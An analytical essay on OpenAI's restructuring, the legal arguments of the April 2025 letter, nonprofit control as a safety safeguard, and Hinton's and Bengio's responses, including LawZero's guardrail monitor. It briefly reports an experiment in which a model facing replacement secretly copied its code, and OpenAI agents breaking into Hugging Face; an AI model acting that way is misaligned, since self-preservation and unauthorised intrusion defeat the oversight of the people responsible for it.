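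The signatories also drew an analogy with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In their version, a nonprofit with a mission to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial controls the project in 1943, then sells control to a for-profit company to fund other good causes. Almost any price seems too low, because the nonprofit gives up its influence just before the technology arrives and can't get it back.

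Altman expected AGI to arrive during Trump's second term, so OpenAI's nonprofit might have given up control only a few years before that control mattered most. Its new grants were also as unrelated to AGI as the imaginary nonprofit's other causes were to nuclear safety.

The analogy is weaker on competition. The Manhattan Project was the whole American effort to build a bomb, while OpenAI was one of several leading AI companies, and controlling OpenAI would not let the charity decide how the others built AGI. The signatories also left money out of their example. If the nuclear nonprofit could no longer pay its scientists, and they were leaving for rival projects with no public mission, its directors might reasonably sell to a buyer who accepted strict safety conditions. The analogy is a good argument against selling control to pay for unrelated grants, but it doesn't rule out every sale.

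The signatories had another argument that did not require a court to rule that no price would be enough for control. OpenAI said the nonprofit would exchange its current economic interest in the business for shares in the PBC. But the nonprofit already owned that interest, so it might receive nothing for giving up control. That would be hard to defend even under ordinary fairness rules. In *Oberly*, the judges noted that a buyer pays extra for a block of shares large enough to control a company.

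### A new purpose or only new activities?

Two months before the letter, Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, also of UCLA, criticised the plan on slightly different grounds in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). They applied *cy pres*, the doctrine that governs changes to a charity's purpose. Under this doctrine, a court allows a change only if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose must be as near as possible to the old.

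Chan Loui and Horwitz thought OpenAI would probably fail at the first stage. OpenAI's purpose was neither unlawful nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than the purpose needs, and OpenAI said it had too little. The remaining ground was impracticability, which courts rarely find. Investors' dislike of the structure might make it harder for OpenAI to build AGI first, but building it first was not the charity's purpose.

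Chan Loui understood OpenAI to be arguing that only the nonprofit's activities would change. The nonprofit would still benefit humanity, but now by spending its share of the profits. She thought this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for OpenAI's nonprofit, whose purpose she saw as tied to its control over how the business developed AGI.

The wording of the certificate supports her argument less clearly. It allowed OpenAI to pursue its purpose by "conducting and/or funding" AI research, and to support related educational, economic and safety policy work. None of the passages she quotes requires the nonprofit to manage a company. A foundation that paid for AI safety research might have fit those terms well, but OpenAI had proposed general grants for health care and education, which would not.

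Chan Loui and Horwitz also did not accept that control was beyond price. They thought the nonprofit could stop being the parent company on these conditions:

- it received fair market value, including compensation for lost control and a share of OpenAI's expected future value, with enough ready money to operate;
- more than half of its directors had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners;
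- its new work included monitoring AI companies, among them the new OpenAI, and reporting on them.

A judge might well have preferred this position to the letter's. It would have let OpenAI restructure, but not by turning the charity into a general grant-maker.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main reason for the plan was to raise money. In its December 2024 announcement, it pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI. It said investors wanted to back it but, for sums of that size, needed conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". In its April court filing, it added that attracting and keeping skilled staff was harder because all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares.

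In April 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, but some of the money depended on its restructuring. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI might have to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. Obsolete reported that SoftBank, the largest investor, could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion.

OpenAI could connect its need for money to its mission, though such a need is not in itself a charitable reason. It had written in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to have a useful influence on AGI, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. If that was true, a charity that managed an underfunded AI company would have little influence over AGI, since others would build it first. Directors who kept control even though it left the company underfunded might themselves be failing the charitable purpose. OpenAI also said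 it was already benefiting the public. More than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them for free.

The nonprofit would also have become very rich. OpenAI had not said how many shares it would receive, but even a tenth of a $300 billion company would be worth $30 billion, over 200 times the $137 million that donors gave in cash. The nonprofit could presumably have sold some shares to fund grants, whereas under the profit cap it might have had to wait for money until investors had been paid in full.

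The signatories replied that the wealth was not a benefit of the plan, because the nonprofit already held the economic interest that made it rich. It could also make grants without giving up control, and had given more than $10 million in fiscal year 2020. Both points are correct, but they do not address the problem of available cash.

The signatories noted that OpenAI had blamed its fundraising difficulties on investors' unfamiliarity with capped profits, but had not explained why a simpler capital structure required the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI had also complained that the board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. The signatories answered that the board could consider them whenever this advanced the charitable purpose, but could not put them ahead of that purpose. They suspected that OpenAI wanted to remove this restriction.

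OpenAI gave a better answer in May 2025, when its lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual governance. Obsolete pointed out that Bloomberg had called OpenAI's October 2024 funding round oversubscribed. Both statements could be true if some investors stayed away while others offered more than OpenAI wanted. They suggest that the structure made fundraising harder, but not that OpenAI would have run out of money by keeping it.

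### Competitors and China

The signatories accepted that the 2019 structure made OpenAI less competitive. They thought OpenAI had chosen that disadvantage on purpose, and that a charity could not justify removing its safeguards just by pointing to companies that had no duty to the public. For competitive advantage to count as a charitable reason, OpenAI would have to show that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI before its rivals did.

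They doubted that OpenAI could show this, and listed complaints about its safety testing, lobbying and treatment of departing staff. They also pointed out that OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first was its main difference from its competitors, so there would be less reason to want it to win the race if it gave up that duty to do so.

This argument works well against a general appeal to competition. It is less convincing if a weaker OpenAI would leave AGI to companies that had never had such a duty. The directors would then have to weigh a public benefit corporation with a weak duty to the public against a charity-run company that no longer mattered.

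The signatories also expected OpenAI to argue that an American company must build AGI before a Chinese one. OpenAI had told the White House's science office that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The signatories replied that OpenAI was not the only leading American AI organisation. If national competition was the concern, the nonprofit could offer its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. The Charter's stop-and-assist commitment already provided for something similar.

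The charity's purpose would probably have allowed OpenAI to give its technology to a competitor, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI doing so. After the events of November 2023, a board that tried could expect staff and investors to resist. The signatories added that the profit motive might hurt American interests, since Nvidia was lobbying for weaker limits on chip exports to China, but one chip maker's lobbying is weak evidence of what an AI company would do.

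### How much would a court leave to the directors?

Delaware courts normally defer to directors' business judgment if they act "loyally and carefully", in the words of *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law. OpenAI's independent directors could have sought that deference if they had studied the alternatives and concluded in good faith that a richer company outside the charity's control would do more for humanity. In *Oberly*, the court said it would look more closely at decisions that threatened a charity's purpose, but it did not say how much more closely. An attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the directors had endangered the purpose itself, rather than made an arguable choice of strategy.

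The Charter makes the directors' conclusion easier to defend. By promising to assist another project, OpenAI had accepted that the charity might sometimes serve its purpose best by helping an organisation it did not control. The signatories could answer that the promise covers only a value-aligned, safety-conscious project, and that OpenAI had not shown its PBC would remain one. But they would then be asking a court to disagree with the directors about how a company is likely to behave, which courts try to avoid.

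The signatories also conceded in a footnote that a commercial company could, in principle, build AGI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from its charitable status, so it should not abandon that promise under the pressure its structure was meant to resist. Hinton made much the same point in his own statements. The promise is a good reason to hold OpenAI to its word, but the concession weakens the claim that no sale of control could ever be lawful, because the directors might find a way to sell control to a responsible company without endangering the nonprofit's purpose.

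Weiss questioned whether nonprofit control was worth defending. Investors, founders and technology partners can pressure a board because the company needs their money, computing power or knowledge. Outside directors who care about the public may give in rather than let the company fail, and they may know too little about its technology to notice a danger that insiders would see. Unusual structures can also drive away capital and talent. So Weiss advised policymakers to look at who really holds power before treating a rollback as a reason to intervene.

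That is good advice for a legislator deciding whether other AI companies should copy OpenAI. But OpenAI was already a charity, so Bonta and Jennings had to enforce its purpose whether or not its structure was a good model. The signatories also anticipated the objection that the structure had failed to restrain OpenAI. They wrote that if the company broke its commitment, the answer was to enforce the commitment rather than remove it.

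Their case was strongest against the plan as OpenAI had published it. The plan promised no payment for control, left out most of the safeguards and would have spent the charity's money on causes with little connection to AGI. Their case was weaker against a sale with strict conditions, and no Delaware precedent settled the matter.

### What the signatories asked for

The letter ended with 13 questions for the attorneys general to investigate. Several concerned the board's reasoning, including which alternatives it had considered and why safeguards that Altman praised in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024. Others were about whether the board had approved funding that depended on the restructuring, which directors took part in the decision, and whether any of them would receive shares. Under *Oberly*, the directors' interests could have determined who had to prove what in court.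 The remaining questions covered the PBC's board, the profit caps, the ownership of AGI, and who could take action if the new company harmed humanity.

The signatories also asked Bonta and Jennings to stop the plan and preserve these terms:

- the leaders of the organisation building AGI have a fiduciary duty to the mission;
- every other goal, including profit and winning the race to AGI, comes second;
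- the attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest in the matter can enforce that priority in court;
- investors' profits remain subject to a cap, and all money above it goes directly to benefiting humanity;
- OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment;
- AGI belongs to the nonprofit, or to a similar body whose only responsibility is to ensure its responsible use for humanity's benefit.

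The signatories also wanted a stronger board. They asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the board's decision, and for a majority of directors with no direct or indirect personal interest in the business. This majority requirement was stricter than OpenAI's own test, which covered only equity. The board would also need its own staff and budget, prompt information from management, and enough expertise to recognise a conflict with the mission. The attorneys general, or an independent body they appointed, would oversee the changes.

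An attorney general could not simply order all of this. The Delaware Supreme Court had confirmed that courts can remove a disloyal director of a charity, but in the same case Oberly had sought independent directors for the Kirby foundation's board and did not get them. Bonta and Jennings had more bargaining power than that precedent suggests, because a lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past the end of the year, when OpenAI might have had to start returning its investors' money.

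## Why would nonprofit control make advanced AI safer?

Besides the legal argument about the duties of a charity's directors, opponents of the plan made a safety argument about how companies behave under competition. An AI company usually earns more if it releases a capable model before its rivals do. Thorough testing delays the release and takes up staff and computing power that could go into products, so a company in a close race will tend to test less than it should. A board with no duty to shareholders can refuse or postpone a release even if this costs the business a lot of money.

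Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model gives useful help to people trying to make a biological weapon. They ask for two more months to fix it, but a competitor is about to launch, and the delay would cost $1 billion in sales. A charity's directors can agree to the delay without considering investors' losses. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can agree too, but they have to weigh the $1 billion against the danger. The two boards might well make the same decision if the danger is obvious. Their different duties matter more when the evidence of danger is uncertain but the financial loss from waiting is clear.

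The profit motive also protects people least against the dangers that Hinton and Bengio worry about. A model that leaks customers' data would lose OpenAI business, so even a board that cares only about profit has a reason to hold it back. But most victims of a biological attack, or of an AI system that escaped human control, would never have bought anything from OpenAI, and the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

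OpenAI's leaders used to make much the same argument. Not for Private Gain quotes Altman as saying in 2017 that he never wanted to make decisions "to benefit shareholders". OpenAI made the stop-and-assist commitment because it thought the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. In 2022 Altman said that "the safety features and incentives" were perhaps the most important part of the nonprofit approach to preserve.

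### Which parts of the argument the two men have made

Both men have said that competition makes companies reckless. When he launched LawZero, Bengio compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails. He wrote that competition between companies and countries "incentivizes them to accelerate without sufficient caution". Nonprofit control of one American company could do little about the rivalry between countries.

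Hinton puts more weight on money. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, within days of the April letter's publication, he told CBS a profit-driven arms race might be speeding up the danger. That August, Fortune (2025) reported his view that most of the industry's leaders were not asking where AI would eventually lead. By October 2026 he was blunter, telling the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understood the risks but would "rather have the money", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He called this his belief, and such a claim about motives would be hard to prove.

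At a Geneva conference in April 2026, Hinton guessed that "maybe one percent" of work on AI went into making it safe, according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026).

Neither Hinton nor Bengio has explained in detail why a nonprofit's board would stop a dangerous release. Hinton endorsed that claim by signing the April letter, but his own statements were about OpenAI keeping its promise. Bengio chose a nonprofit, LawZero, for his own work, which shows some faith in that structure. But LawZero was set up to do research, so its board did not face OpenAI's choice between delaying a product for safety and launching it.

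### OpenAI's record under nonprofit control

The signatories of the April letter used OpenAI's recent conduct to argue that humanity would not obviously be better off if OpenAI won the race to AGI. Two of their examples concern testing. Citing the Financial Times, they wrote that OpenAI's tests had reportedly become "less thorough with insufficient time and resources" to find and reduce risks. They also cited the Washington Post's report that the company had rushed safety tests to meet a release date. If the reports were accurate, OpenAI acted as one would expect from the safety argument.

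The signatories also accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to the team responsible for AGI safety. They cited a May 2024 Fortune report that relied on unnamed sources. How a company allocates computing power is a good test of its priorities, because chips running safety experiments can't train the next model or serve customers. Computing power is also OpenAI's largest expense, so keeping the promise would have cost more as demand for its products grew.

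Another complaint was that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign very restrictive agreements not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the April letter, said he gave up equity he had already earned so that he could speak freely, according to VentureBeat. Altman apologised in May 2024 for the clause that threatened such equity, and said OpenAI had never used it. But even an unused threat can keep people from reporting dangers, which leaves a board unable to act on them.

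The remaining examples are weaker. The signatories wrote that OpenAI supported AI regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. They also wrote that Altman had said it might soon be important to limit the world's computing power, while he was trying to arrange trillions of dollars' worth of new infrastructure. These examples might be good reasons to distrust OpenAI's public statements, but they don't show that it released an unsafe product. A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill.

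All of this happened under the 2019 structure, while the nonprofit's board had the final say over the business. The examples are therefore evidence of commercial pressure, but also evidence against the safeguard that the signatories wanted to keep. The board had even used its greatest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, but he was reinstated. The signatories' answer, that the attorneys general should enforce the commitment, works for a decision as large as the restructuring. An attorney general seems less likely to learn in time that testers had one week instead of four, or to persuade a judge that this threatened the charity's purpose.

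Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without nonprofit control, so the examples don't show that it was useless. Managers may never propose a plan that they expect the board to reject, and such restraint would leave no record. But nonprofit control could make AI safer only if directors knew what was happening in the company and were willing to overrule its managers.

### Employees as a source of warnings

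In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 letter that Hinton and Bengio endorsed, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, they argued, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

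They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics through their equity;
- give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff raise concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

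These proposals fit well with nonprofit control. An anonymous warning to the board is more useful if the directors can act on it without first considering shareholders. The employees doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. The 2019 structure left most of those incentives in place, but it gave the charity's board the power to overrule people who acted on them. Hinton could therefore reasonably support both letters.

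The employees saw themselves as a substitute for government oversight that did not yet exist. Their proposals would have helped a good board, but each company would have had to adopt them voluntarily.

### Would a slower OpenAI make AI safer?

Even a well-informed board that delays a dangerous model may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar one the next week. The delay reduces overall risk only if OpenAI's model is more dangerous than what is already available, other companies also wait, or OpenAI uses the time to find a fix that others adopt. The delay could even increase the risk if a less careful company takes the lead. This is probably the best safety argument against restricting only one company.

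The argument depends on OpenAI being more careful than its rivals, but every leading lab has had reasons to think this about itself. The writer Sebastian Mallaby points out in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Altman and Musk then discussed OpenAI as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and the people who left to start Anthropic thought OpenAI was not safe enough. Musk had warned about extinction for years before he founded xAI. If each founder reasons that someone less careful will otherwise win, more companies join the race.

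This history does not refute the argument, because one lab might be more careful than the others, but OpenAI would need to show that it is that lab. The argument does show that nonprofit control is more valuable when OpenAI is well ahead, or when its example influences others, than when several companies are about equally advanced.

Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the technology. Altman told Politico in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). He linked this to his preference for lighter regulation while society learns to cope. A charity whose purpose is to benefit all of humanity would have to count those lost benefits too, so its directors should not always prefer to wait.

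Altman's reasoning works best for harms that society can repair. Hinton in effect replies that some harms are permanent. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes his remark to the Guardian that if AI takes over, "you don’t get a second chance". People who agree that this could happen will accept much longer delays than people who expect ordinary accidents.

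### Bengio's alternative

Bengio started a separate organisation, LawZero, instead of trying to preserve OpenAI's structure. The Mila institute incubated LawZero and became its operating partner. According to LawZero (2025), its first donors included the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the grantmaker Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. The leading companies, by contrast, are increasingly building agents, which are AI systems that plan and act to reach a goal. Bengio worries that agents may deceive people or try to preserve themselves. In one experiment he describes, a model learned that its operators were about to replace it and secretly copied its code to where the new version would run.

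An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Bengio's Scientist AI would treat writing as an observation that needs an explanation. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. The system would express its explanations as readable chains of reasoning, which Bengio models as latent variables, hidden causes that account for the observed facts. It would then calculate the probability that one statement is true given others. It would have no memory between questions, which would leave it less able to pursue a plan.

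Bengio wants to use these probabilities as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate

P(harm | the proposed action and its context),

the probability that the action causes harm, given what the system knows. If harm was likely, it would block the action. For example, an agent might ask to delete some files, and the guardrail might put the probability of harm at 4 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, it would refuse.

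Someone has to choose the guardrail's limit, and a strict one would also block many harmless actions and make the agent less useful. A company in a hurry would therefore have a reason to relax the limit or switch the guardrail off. The same commercial pressure that shortens safety tests could weaken Scientist AI, however well it works. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argued for regulation as well as the technology.

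In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution for AI's biggest safety risks. He was assessing his own project, so other researchers' tests of it will be better evidence.

### Can LawZero avoid OpenAI's need for capital?

LawZero avoids part of the problem because it does not have to win customers or build AGI first, but it still needs far more money than it started with. A Gates Foundation grant brought its total to $35 million, according to The Quantum Record's *‘Godfather of AI’ Proposes New Type of Neural Network*. In September 2026, about fifteen months after the launch, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec.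 Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero said it needed the computing power to do its research at scale, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. OpenAI also began with donations, then found it needed much more computing power. Unlike OpenAI, Bengio has so far obtained computing power without selling anyone a right to profits. Still, C$300 million is less than 1 percent of the $40 billion OpenAI raised in spring 2025.

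Whether that is enough depends on how capable a guardrail has to be. If a fairly small model can recognise dangerous actions by a much larger one, LawZero can avoid competing for capital. If the guardrail has to understand the world about as well as the agent it monitors, its costs will rise with those of the leading companies. Bengio also hopes to use Scientist AI as the basis for safe agents, which could cost even more.

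Government money brings its own pressures, although LawZero said at its launch that it would be insulated from them. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the funding would help build AI "on Canadian terms". Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, spoke of technological sovereignty. Neither asked for a financial return, and nothing suggests that either government has interfered with the research. But a nonprofit that depends on two governments for most of its budget may find it hard to refuse them, just as OpenAI found it hard to refuse its investors.

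### Where the two men put their trust in late 2026

Hinton wants governments to regulate AI companies and slow them down. He had been saying since at least June 2025 that AI companies, like oil companies, resist "regulations with teeth". BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says AI companies resistant to "regulations with teeth"* reported the comparison from a debate in Toronto. In September 2026 Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, but Hinton was sceptical. He told NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that the companies say they want regulation, but "if you suggest any particular regulation, they don't want it".

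That month he also briefed members of the United States Congress, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He thought they had about a year to put safeguards in place, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He told reporters that AI was already designing better AI and said, "We need to slow down".

In the Guardian interview, Hinton proposed a body like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Before releasing a model, a company would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm. He compared the alternative to the case of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects before the lawsuits came. He also said he did not trust Altman at all, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

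A regulator of this kind would do some of what the April signatories wanted from OpenAI's board, since people with no stake in the profits would decide whether a release went ahead. It would also cover OpenAI's American competitors, so a careful company would lose less by waiting. The company would have to prove its case before release, whereas an attorney general who enforces a charitable purpose usually has to wait until the directors have failed. That proof would be hard to provide, because a drug trial can measure common side effects, but no trial of reasonable size could show that a model will never cause a rare catastrophe.

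Both men also signed an October 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Bengio wrote beside his signature that scientists must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. A ban would need agreement between countries, including the United States and China, to deal with the international competition he had described in June 2025.

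By September 2026 Bengio was emphasizing technical work more than Hinton was. When Canada and Germany announced their funding, he said the priority must be "building solutions to make this technology safe" and offering people alternative models they can trust, and that innovation and public safety "can and must advance together". Even if Scientist AI works, its effect will depend on whether companies that build agents adopt it, and without regulation they could decide that it slows their products down too much.

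## Why did OpenAI drop its first plan, and what did the second leave unsettled?

OpenAI withdrew its December 2024 plan on 5 May 2025, thirteen days after its board received the April letter. In an announcement that included a letter from Altman to employees, OpenAI (2025) promised that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. OpenAI kept most of the old plan. The business would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit would still exchange its existing interest for an amount of shares supported by independent financial advisers.

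On a call with reporters that day, Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, partly explained what OpenAI meant by control. He said the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the same people who sat on its own board (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). He declined to say how large a stake the nonprofit would have. The nonprofit had managed the business directly since 2019, but under the May plan it would only choose the directors who managed it.

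OpenAI also confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He presumably meant that a single dominant company could collect a huge share of the world's wealth, and that competition now makes this unlikely. But if competition keeps profits modest, high caps take little from investors, so there is little to gain by removing them. Such caps matter most if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. Later investors apparently had much lower caps, which could have applied at more ordinary levels of success. Altman made a better argument for simplicity, telling reporters that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do".

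The legal review continued after the announcement, and neither California nor Delaware let the plan proceed until October. Bonta's office said on the day of the announcement that it was still reviewing the plan, although The Decoder (2025) wrote that authorities in both states had approved the new structure.

### Who was pressing OpenAI, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | Jennings opens Delaware's review |
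| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI publishes its first plan |
| 10 February 2025 | Musk and other investors offer $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets |
| 17 February 2025 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI is considering special voting rights for the nonprofit |
| 9 April 2025 | California nonprofits and labour groups petition Bonta |
| Mid-April 2025 | Twelve former employees ask to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit |
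| 17 April 2025 | The organisers send the April letter to both attorneys general |
| 22 April 2025 | OpenAI's board receives the April letter |
| The week before 5 May 2025 | A federal judge lets some of Musk's claims go to trial |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI announces its second plan |

OpenAI said its board made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. Jennings gave much the same account. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credited the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. It also said she had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, and that keeping the nonprofit in control of the PBC had been one of her three aims from the start.

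Bonta claimed an even longer involvement. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), his office had spent a year and a half investigating the two plans. Counted back from October 2025, the investigation would have started in spring 2024, well before OpenAI published anything about them, so he may have rounded up. His office had certainly asked OpenAI questions by January 2025.

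Everyone involved had a motive to tell the story this way. OpenAI still needed both offices to let its plan proceed, and the attorneys general could take credit for a popular result. Still, their accounts agree, and the attorneys general had more power over OpenAI than anyone else who objected. A lawsuit from either state could easily have run past the end-of-2025 deadline that some of OpenAI's investors had set. Pressure from the two offices is therefore the best-supported explanation. The other explanations could still be partly right, since the attorneys general may have learned from the people who wrote to them.

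The concession also did little harm to OpenAI's fundraising. Altman said it might be easier to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that the new structure was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. He also said that SoftBank, the largest investor in that spring's funding round, had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from the company's perspective, Obsolete reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

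Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. SoftBank had invested on the understanding that OpenAI would restructure, so if both men were right, the new structure hardly differed from the old one. They were probably looking at different parts of the plan. SoftBank would get uncapped ordinary shares, and Taylor could tell the public that the nonprofit still chose who ran the company.

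### The petition of 9 April

Unlike the April signatories, the Californian petitioners wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to lose its charitable assets. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues, 2025) argued that the nonprofit had already failed to protect them. The petitioners ran community foundations, legal aid groups, unions and other organisations, including the San Francisco Foundation and the California Teamsters' public affairs council.

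They gave three main examples of failure:

- The board could not make its dismissal of Altman last in November 2023, which they took as proof that investors and staff were really in charge.
- OpenAI had dropped the commitment to open-source its technology from its stated purpose, after accepting donations under the old wording.
- Microsoft's investment reportedly entitled it to up to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its money, and then to 49 percent, while the nonprofit got 2 percent, until Microsoft reached a cap of $92 billion.

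They asked Bonta to investigate, sue to halt the restructuring, and move the assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI. They modeled this on California's treatment of nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, when regulators insisted that billions of dollars go to new, independent foundations.

OpenAI did not give them what they asked for in May, because its nonprofit kept its assets and a form of control. The result was closer to what the April signatories wanted. But Jennings also wanted the nonprofit to keep control, so the letter may not have caused the change.

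The petition did not start California's investigation either. According to the petition, Bonta had already opened one in response to concerns "previously raised by ourselves and others". Some of the signatories may well have helped persuade him to do so. Catherine Bracy, who signed for the Tech Equity Collaborative, later made this claim in a Fortune commentary headlined *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), though she is not a neutral judge of her own campaign.

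OpenAI did pay attention to people like the petitioners. In April it appointed a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. Its members included Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, former head of The California Endowment, a foundation whose current chief executive signed the petition. The commission asked each petitioner for suggestions. OpenAI never said which "civic leaders" had influenced the board, but its lawyers later used the same phrase for the petitioners, and it describes heads of Californian charities better than a computer scientist in Toronto like Hinton.

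### The former employees' brief

The twelve former employees addressed a court, not an attorney general. They argued that nonprofit control had been a "crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy, had helped the company attract and keep talent, and was a "fundamental safeguard" for the mission. According to Fortune, five of them also signed the April letter: Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry.

There is no direct evidence that the former employees' brief changed the board's mind, but OpenAI's lawyers quoted it with apparent approval in their May letter to Bonta to show that the 2019 structure had served the mission. Two pages later, they wrote that the same structure made it hard for OpenAI to compete because it did not offer employees ordinary shares. Both could be true, since some people joined for the mission and others wanted conventional pay. The former employees had at least shown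 that OpenAI could also lose recruits by abandoning the nonprofit.

### Musk's lawsuit and his bid

Days before the announcement, the judge in Musk's case dismissed some claims but let others go to trial the following year. Investors therefore faced the risk that a court might later undo a restructuring. Altman apparently told reporters on a call that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the change, according to Oreskovic (2025) in *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, who added a sceptical "Sure." He also said on the call, "You all are obsessed with Elon", according to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025).

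Altman's denial is weak evidence, because he could hardly have said anything else about a competitor who was suing him. If OpenAI did hope to end the case by keeping the nonprofit in control, it failed. Musk's lawyer called the change a dodge that left the main issue unresolved.

The takeover bid by Musk and several for-profit investors may have mattered more than the lawsuit. They made the bid on 10 February 2025, according to The Mendocino Voice. Taylor testified in May 2026 that the formal offer surprised him, DW reported. A week after the bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to protect itself against a hostile takeover. Such rights can let a shareholder outvote others who own more of the company. So two months before the petition and the April letter, OpenAI was already considering a way for the nonprofit to keep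 control.

The bid also made it expensive to take control away from the nonprofit. OpenAI might have preferred a modest valuation of the charity's interest, but there was now a public offer of $97.4 billion, and the petitioners told Bonta to treat that as a minimum. OpenAI could avoid the question of what control was worth by not selling it. Its lawyers wrote in May that because the new plan involved "no change in control", the bid would be irrelevant even if it had been genuine, which they insisted it was not.

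This doesn't prove that the board kept the nonprofit in control because of the bid. A company may consider special votes as a defence and still intend to give up nonprofit control later. But the idea was already under discussion in February, which is hard to reconcile with crediting it to the April letter.

### What the timing shows about Hinton

ProMarket's *OpenAI abandons move to for profit status after backlash* (2025) presents the reversal as a response to public criticism and features the April letter prominently. The dates are consistent with this, since OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the board made its decision "this month", meaning May, when directors already had the letter. The letter could have convinced an undecided director, or made it easier for directors to defend a choice they were already leaning towards.

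The letter cannot have started the process, though, because Jennings opened her review six months before Hinton signed. Thirteen days is also a short time for a board to receive a 25-page legal argument, rethink a plan that had taken it more than a year, consult two state governments and make sure its investors would accept the result. Most of that work had probably begun before 22 April.

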